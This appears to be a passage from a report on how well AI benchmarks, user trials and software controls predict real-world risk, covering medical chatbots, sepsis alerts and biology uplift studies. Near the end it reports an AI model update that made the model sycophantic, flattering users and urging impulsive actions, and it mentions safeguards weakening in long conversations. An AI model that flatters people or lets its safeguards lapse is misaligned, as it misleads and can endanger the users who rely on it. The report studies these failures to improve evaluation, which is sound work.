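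Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its creators described it as useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. But a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to solve the problems, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with reasoning. The reviewers consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

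Answer format can also distort a score. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 90% of medical questions but adds a sentence that the scoring program can't read to a tenth of those answers. It scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, losing nine points because of formatting rather than medical knowledge. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a structured format for at least some answers, and 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with the expected answer.

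A high score on a medical licensing exam is evidence that the health chatbot has medical knowledge. Unlike an exam question, though, a message from the parent of a feverish child doesn't include all the relevant facts. A safe response might be to ask the child's age, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't let the chatbot do.

For the review, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 experts then read the ones that introduced a benchmark. Of the articles they read, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area.

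These figures reflect what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The review covers articles from 2018 to 2024 and excludes tests that companies published without peer review, including some that developers now use to make safety decisions. Still, about half the time, a risk assessor who picks a published benchmark by its name will find no argument that it measures what the name suggests.

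### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. If c is the share of questions that leaked, a is the model's true accuracy, and it remembers every leaked answer, then:

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 76% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) if a fifth of the test questions leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Contamination also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If 1,000 of the clinicians' 3,000 questions were in the training data, only the other 2,000 are evidence of how the model handles new questions, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

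A model's test score can overstate its ability without any cheating. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which can include test questions that people have posted. Bean and colleagues also point out that when researchers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, the methods gradually become suited to that benchmark, even if no model has seen the questions.

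The most direct remedy is to write new questions. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, it was concerned that the model might have seen older flaws in training, so it built an additional test using flaws from the previous three months. Another remedy is to keep some questions private and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, introduced as a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Across 86 models in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If models had memorised the public questions, their scores on those questions should have been higher.

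In July, NIST began the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that keeps all of its test data secret (NIST, 2026). Organisations submit a task and data that nobody else can access, and developers volunteer models for testing. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme is still very small. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), it started with results from a single model, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests.

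Keeping test questions secret protects against contamination but doesn't make the test valid. It may make validity harder to judge, because outsiders can't read the questions to check whether they measure the right thing.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A benchmark score can be used to estimate how well a model does on the benchmark's own items, or how well it would do on all the similar items that the benchmark's developers might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

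Suppose a model gets the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong every time testers run a 200-question benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all the possible questions from which the 200 were sampled, is less certain. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. Running the same questions again would not narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

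The authors recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the probability P that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is given by:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = θ − b

A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (b = 0), a 97% chance on an easy one (b = −2) and a 38% chance on a hard one (b = 2). The method treats the difficulties in the benchmark as a sample from a wider distribution and estimates generalized accuracy by averaging the model's chance of a correct answer over that distribution.

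Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to those from a plain average, but with narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose the higher scorer from such a pair might get no better accuracy on new questions.

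The method also shows where models make errors and how consistently they make them. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which questions the models found difficult. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. A model tended to get a given table question either right every time or wrong every time, but it was more likely to give different answers to the same argument question on different runs.

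The choice of control depends on whether a model's failures are consistent. If it always fails on the same questions, the company can look for what they have in common and send similar questions to a person. If it fails unpredictably, the company can't sort the questions in advance, but it may catch errors by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers.

These conclusions apply only to "similar items". Evaluators can use the statistics to generalize from 200 exam questions to thousands of others that nobody wrote, but not to a worried parent's message. The mixed model also needs more assumptions than a plain average, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

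### What NIST asks of evaluators

NIST has also drafted general, voluntary guidance on running benchmarks, AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft from January to the end of March 2026. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises NIST's main requests to evaluators. They should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. For each benchmark, they should record whether it measures that property directly or through a proxy. They should decide carefully whether the model may use the internet, where it might find the answers. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors, and claim no more than the benchmark covers. NIST also cautions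 that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable answers better than subjective tasks or tasks that involve a person.

A company that followed this advice would avoid most of the mistakes described so far. It would have to state on its own form that it was using a medical exam as a stand-in for advice to parents, and someone might then object to the substitution.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in its own guidance. Its *Best Practice* warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. A program can check whether the chatbot named the right medicine, but checking whether a frightened parent would understand the answer is much harder. The network recommends comparing automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

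Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure but argues that it concentrates on capability and neglects reliability. It recommends that evaluators also measure whether a system gives the same result each time, whether it copes with rewording and other small changes, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how bad its failures are. It notes that NIST's own risk framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The draft discusses repeating each test but, according to the comment, mainly treats repetition as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

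The Princeton group tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The group tested the models as agents, which can go wrong at many steps, so the finding might not apply to a model that only answers questions.

### Right once and right every time

Newer evidence suggests that the criticism does apply to such models, though less strongly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn. The questions came in groups of four that tested the same skill with different details, and each model answered every question six times.

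The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

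Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers all have to be right. If each answer from GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, it would get 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the groups completely right. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

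The rule of three assumes independent tests, so it gives too low a limit when errors are concentrated. If clinicians ask 500 questions six times each, they have 3,000 answers, but the repeats don't help them find a fault that appears every time. For such faults, the sample is 500 and the limit is 0.6% instead of 0.1%. Rewording the questions is a better use of the clinicians' time. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group, so each variant was nearly an independent test.

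The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which wouldn't affect a chatbot that handles only text. There is also no comparable human figure, because nobody asked people to answer the questions 16 times. On one try, without a calculator or other aids, people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores.

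Models also differed in consistency on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests models on scientific images and lets them use tools. Many models solved a similar number of the 161 tasks at least once in three attempts, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 tasks in all three attempts.

### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Ordinary accuracy treats a wrong guess the same as an admission of not knowing, but a confident wrong guess is usually much worse for a person who relies on the answer.

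The AA-Omniscience benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported in its first results that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By autumn 2026, hallucination rates differed widely among the leading models, at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

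Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first model answers 236 incorrectly (a rate of 59%) and declines 164, while the second answers 16 incorrectly (4%) and declines 384. Their accuracy is identical, but the first gives false information nearly 15 times as often.

A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis recorded, 1%. The firm's combined score adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so the two models in the example would score about 36 and 58. In this score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. A hospital would probably want a heavier penalty for wrong answers, and can apply its own to the same results.

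GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam but guessed the most of these four models on AA-Omniscience. The two results are compatible because the first test uses easy questions and the second covers facts that a model may not know. A company that chose its health chatbot on the first result alone could find that it guesses when people ask about rare diseases.

A model can also give its confidence as a number, which helps a bank decide which cases to pass to an employee. The confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to reward calibration in its index of "decision models", which choose among options or extract facts and don't act. A right answer scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, with higher confidence raising the score for a right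 answer and lowering it for a wrong one. One part of the index checks whether a model's probabilities stay the same when testers reorder the options or turn a yes/no question into its negative. The three best models scored 72 or 73 out of 100.

### What a risk assessor can infer from a score

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI tests, recommends starting from the claim someone wants to make. It judges validity by whether the evidence supports that claim, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The table applies this to the health chatbot's 3,000 clean answers.

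| Claim | Whether the test supports it | What else the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot made no serious error in this test | Yes, if the clinicians graded correctly | A second opinion on some of the grades |
| It makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 of last month's questions | Yes, with 95% confidence, if the questions are a random sample from last month | Evidence that the tests were independent |
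| It will do as well next month | Only if neither the model nor the questions change much | A new sample each month |
| Fewer than five people a day will come to harm | No | The share of people who act on a wrong answer, which requires trials with human users |
| It can't help anyone make a weapon | No | Tests by experts who try hard to get such help |

On a test for dangerous abilities, a high score is the bad result. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers prompted it poorly. The International Network warns that evaluators can badly misjudge a model's abilities without serious efforts to bring them out. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

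An assessor cannot infer the severity of a model's errors from its accuracy, because most scores count every error equally. Suppose two chatbots each give 10,000 answers. The first makes 200 errors, 50 of them dangerous, and the second makes 400, 10 of them dangerous. The first scores 98% and the second 96%, but the second is safer. The assessor would have to read the errors to find this out.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring the risk of either, because faults in the test may affect both equally. But the testers have to use the same version of the test for both models. When Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

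A company that wants to make a claim about its users will usually have to build its own test. NIST released a draft method for this in August 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method has four stages and begins from the organisation's objectives. For the health chatbot, a few thousand real messages with their spelling mistakes left in would probably make a better test than any published benchmark.

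## Whether test results hold once people use the model

Even a test built from real messages evaluates only the model's replies. When a parent asks a model about a child's fever, what happens to the child also depends on what the parent types, how she understands the answer, and what she does next. A model without agency does nothing more after it answers, so testing it without users omits most of the steps between an answer and an injury.

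### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models and users together in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

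Participants imagined that the scenario was happening to them, chose a level of care, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. For most, this was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

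| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 46% (estimate) | No significant difference from people using a model |

The 46% is an estimate because the researchers compared the groups by odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If the people using models were right 33% of the time, their odds were 0.33 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.49. The control group's odds were then about 0.49 × 1.76 ≈ 0.87, which is a 46% chance of being right.

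People with a model were worse than people with a search engine at working out what might be wrong, and no better at deciding what to do about it. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices about care were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The scoring probably makes the gap between the models and their users look larger than it was. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a long answer had a better chance than a short one. People named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this doesn't explain why the control group did better than people who used the models.

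The models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on medical tests. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether newer models would also help people more. The participants were also not ill. A person with real chest pain has more reason to read carefully but may be too frightened to do so.

Professionals can have the same difficulty. The researchers cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

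### Where the exchange broke down

The transcripts show that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with people, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. Fewer than 35% of people's final answers included one, a further drop of at least 34 points.

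The first loss happened largely because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave the model only part of the information it needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot that advises the public needs to be able to interview people too.

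The second loss happened because people could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant relied on the model because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

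The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would produce the opposite advice. But some participants noticed errors and steered the conversation away from them.

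A developer would need different remedies for the two losses. Training a model to ask about missing symptoms might reduce the first, while a shorter answer with one clear recommendation might reduce the second. Either change could backfire, for instance if people give up after several questions, so the developer would have to test each change with users.

An exam would not have revealed these problems. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% needed to pass, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with how well people did, so a company could not have used them to predict which medical topics would cause its customers the most trouble.

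### Long conversations

The Oxford participants discussed one scenario at a time and then stopped, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours. A safeguard that works in the first exchange may fail by the two-hundredth.

In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In the post's example, the model correctly suggests a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

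A long conversation would be riskier than a short one even if the safeguards never weakened, because it gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is 0.1% at every turn. Over 200 turns, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%. If the safeguards do weaken, and the chance per turn rises to 0.5% in the second hundred turns, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 45%. A test of single questions would measure only the initial 0.1% chance per turn.

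Testers can separate the two effects by inserting the same worrying message at the start of some conversations and after 200 turns in others. If the model responds equally well in both, the safeguards have not weakened, and the added risk comes only from the number of turns. If it responds worse after 200 turns, the developer could retrain the model on long conversations or have it start over after a certain length.

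In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, mainly because the models became less consistent. This is relevant to the Oxford result, since people who describe their symptoms a few at a time are also giving the model information in pieces. But the conversations were short and involved tasks such as writing code, so the study doesn't show how well safeguards hold after hours of talk about someone's despair.

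In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its newer models were over 95% reliable in long conversations about sensitive subjects. It had selected the test scenarios because they were likely to cause failures, and it graded the conversations itself. The company can use such a set to check whether one version is better than the last, but, as with red-team results, outsiders can't use it to estimate how many people get a harmful reply.

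### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Users affect the result even when they type nothing into the model. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, provides a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model updates its estimate throughout the patient's stay, and the hospital can set it to alert staff when the estimate passes a cut-off. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to act.

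In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside check of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

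At the study's cut-off, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Of the sepsis patients it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The other correct alerts would have added little, because doctors were already treating those patients promptly.

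Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside checks of Epic's first model found values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Timing can explain part of such a range. If testers include scores that the model calculated after a doctor had ordered treatment, the results may partly reflect a suspicion that was already in the patient's record.

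Epic has since produced a second version, which hundreds of US hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and gives an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the Michigan figure. But performance still varied a great deal between institutions, and staff still got many alerts, most of them false.

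A fairly accurate sepsis model can produce many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and the model flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else. It flags 40 patients with sepsis and about 142 without, so only 22% of its alerts are correct. Staff may start to ignore the alerts if nearly four in five are false, and the model's accuracy in testing then makes little difference to patients.

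The measured false-alarm rate also depends on whether testers count patients or individual scores. Many studies judge each patient once, for example by the highest score during the stay, but staff may have to deal with every alert. Suppose the model scores a healthy patient every hour for five days, and each score has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. If the scores were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%. Successive scores for the same patient are similar, so the real chance would be lower, but probably still far above 1%.

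The researchers who tested the second version advise hospitals to validate it on their own patients, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some alerts. Many hospitals need this advice, because health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally. A hospital could begin by running the model for a month without showing anyone the alerts, then count how many were false and how many came before a doctor had noticed the problem.

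### Uplift as a difference between groups

An assessor can't learn from a score alone how much difference a model makes, because people would have done something without it. Uplift is that difference. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some people a model, leave the others with the usual resources, and compare the results:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

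Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. The uplift in the Oxford trial was about −13 percentage points for naming a relevant condition and close to zero for choosing the right level of care. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that AI doesn't improve people's performance.

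Developers want high uplift from a health chatbot but as little as possible for biological weapons, which are the subject of many capability thresholds.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had a model.

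Four of the people who had a model (5.2%) and five of those who didn't (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, which is easily explained by chance.

The trial had nine successes, too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without a model and 40.4% with one. The work proved much harder, so they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

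Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' ability to complete the work, but may have given a modest benefit. The upper limit is the most useful figure for a risk assessor because it implies that a tenfold effect is very unlikely for those models and users.

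### Why a null result says little about the next model

Small trials often can't detect effects that would matter. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. If a trial of that size has 55 people in each group and a 10% success rate without a model, it has an 80% chance of detecting uplift only if the model raises the success rate to about 31%. The same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 people in each group.

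Even a large trial of one model would not establish how much its successor would help people. Suppose a project has three stages, and novices using the first model have a 70%, 20% and 40% chance of getting through them. Their overall chance is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 5.6%. If the next model raises the 20% to 60% and is no better at the other two stages, the overall chance triples to 16.8%. Researchers could not foresee this from a trial that recorded only complete successes, because its result would not show that a single stage was holding people back.

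Models also change faster than researchers can study them. During the eight-week laboratory trial, two of the three developers released new models, and the researchers gave participants access to them. When the results appeared in February 2026, all the models in the trial were at least six months old.

People also get better at using a model over time. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use the same model after a few more years of practice. A trial measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know the second, because people will still have the model when they are better at using it. For similar reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

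The control group also changes over time. AI is now built into search engines and office software, so researchers have to decide whether "the usual resources" include it. If they do, each trial measures only the difference between a new model and the last one. Suppose five models in a row each raise the success rate by three percentage points. Each trial would show an uplift too small to cause concern, but people with the fifth model would succeed 15 points more often than people without AI. To measure the total uplift, a developer has to keep at least one control group without AI, although this becomes harder and less realistic each year.

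The practitioners suggested making trials more comparable by using a shared library of tasks, agreeing on what control groups may use, and giving participants similar training in AI beforehand. Researchers could also ask developers to keep a fixed version of the model available for the whole study. A later team could then repeat the trial with a new model, and any change in the result would more likely be due to the model than to the method.

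There is no settled official guidance yet. NIST published an initial public draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. The draft's announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments until 22 February 2027.

### Cost, and whether simulated users can replace people

Developers release new models every few months, and many would say they can't run a trial with people each time. This is a serious difficulty for laboratory work. Participants in the biology trial attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. At $25 an hour, paying them would cost more than $560,000, not including the laboratory and staff.

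But trials that need only a conversation can be quick and cheap. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in under eight weeks. Seven doctors also had to write and review the scenarios. Publication took another 16 months, but a company that wanted results for its own use could skip that delay.

The cheapest substitute is a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating their trial with simulated patients. They gave a model the scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same questions. They ran 300 such conversations.

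| | Models alone | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced part of the loss in naming conditions, so it was more realistic than giving the scenario directly to the model. But the chatbots performed considerably better in the simulation than with real people, and the simulation reproduced none of the loss in choosing care.

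Simulated users did not reliably show which scenarios would go badly for real users. This is a more serious problem than if they had always been too successful by the same amount, which an evaluator could correct for. When simulated users chose the right level of care 10 points more often in one scenario than in another, real users did so only two or three points more often on average, and for two of the three models even this weak relationship could have been chance. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people varied.

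One likely reason is that a language model acting as a patient is still good at reading and writing. It can pick out the important symptoms in the scenario and follow a long answer, the two things the real participants found hard. Better instructions might help it imitate human forgetfulness and impatience. The evidence comes from ten scenarios, one set of instructions and models from 2024, so it doesn't rule out better simulations. But a developer that wants to rely on a simulation should first show that it predicts the results of a trial with people.

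Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with a brain bleed to lie down, the developer has found a real fault, however unrealistic the patient. But if the simulated patients all do well, the developer has learned little about how real patients will do. Simulated users are also the only affordable way to produce thousands of 200-turn conversations.

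Developers could also release a new model in phases, which Paskov and colleagues list among the practitioners' suggestions. A company could give the new version of its health chatbot to a randomly chosen tenth of its users, then ask all users a week later what they did about their symptoms. This would test the chatbot on real patients with real illnesses at very little extra cost. But some patients might be harmed if the new version were worse, and people who did badly might be less likely to reply. The method is also unsuitable for testing whether a model helps with weapons, because the developer needs to know that before anyone outside has the model.

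The health chatbot's company could sensibly test with simulated users first, fix the faults they reveal, and then run a trial with people before a phased release. To detect an increase from 43% to 50% in how often people choose the right care, the trial would need about 800 people in each of two groups. Paying them all at the Oxford rate would cost £3,600.

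## Whether controls built for earlier software and models still work

Developers keep changing their models after testing and releasing them. At this stage, software companies have long approved each change, rerun old tests, patched faults, had people check outputs, vetted suppliers and recorded incidents. Banks, hospitals and AI developers have inherited these controls, most of which date from a time when people wrote programs line by line and a program normally gave the same output for the same input.

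### Approving a change

Under change approval, a company tests a change and has somebody authorise it before release. This assumes that the tests cover whatever the change could break. If the company tests several changes separately, it also assumes that they will be harmless together. Neither assumption held for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

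OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them into one model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

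Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 5, while on all the other signals combined the honest answer scores 6 and the flattering one 9. The total score is a weighted average, and each of three proposed changes would shift 15 percentage points of weight from the main signal to the others.

| Weight of the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
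|---|---|---|
| 80% (before the update) | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 65% (any one change) | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 35% (all three changes) | 6.7 | 7.6 |

A company that tested each change separately would approve all three, then release a model that had learned to flatter.

OpenAI also tested the combined model. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. Despite the testers' impression, the company released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

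The trial with users was weak evidence because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used to train the model. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and the flattering model then scores well on a test based on those ratings. A useful test would have measured something else, such as how often the model agreed with people who were plainly wrong. At two minutes each, grading 500 such conversations would take about 17 hours.

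OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

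This was partly an ordinary management failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. Car engineers who follow ISO 26262 would have had a test for that requirement. Bank supervisors would probably add that the expert testers were competent to challenge the release but lacked the influence to stop it. Change approval can therefore still work for language models, but the company has to test the combined change, measure the behaviour it has promised, and delay a release when there are well-founded doubts about it.

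OpenAI promised much of this. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes are sensible, but the company gave no figures that would let outsiders judge whether they work.

### Approving medical updates in advance

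The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or estimates a patient's risk. Traditionally, manufacturers had to apply again before making a significant change to a device. This suits a device that rarely changes, but the maker of an AI model may want to retrain it every few months. If each application takes longer than that, patients have to wait for improvements.

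The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. After that, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

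Suppose a company sells a model that looks for lung nodules on scans. Its plan might work as follows:

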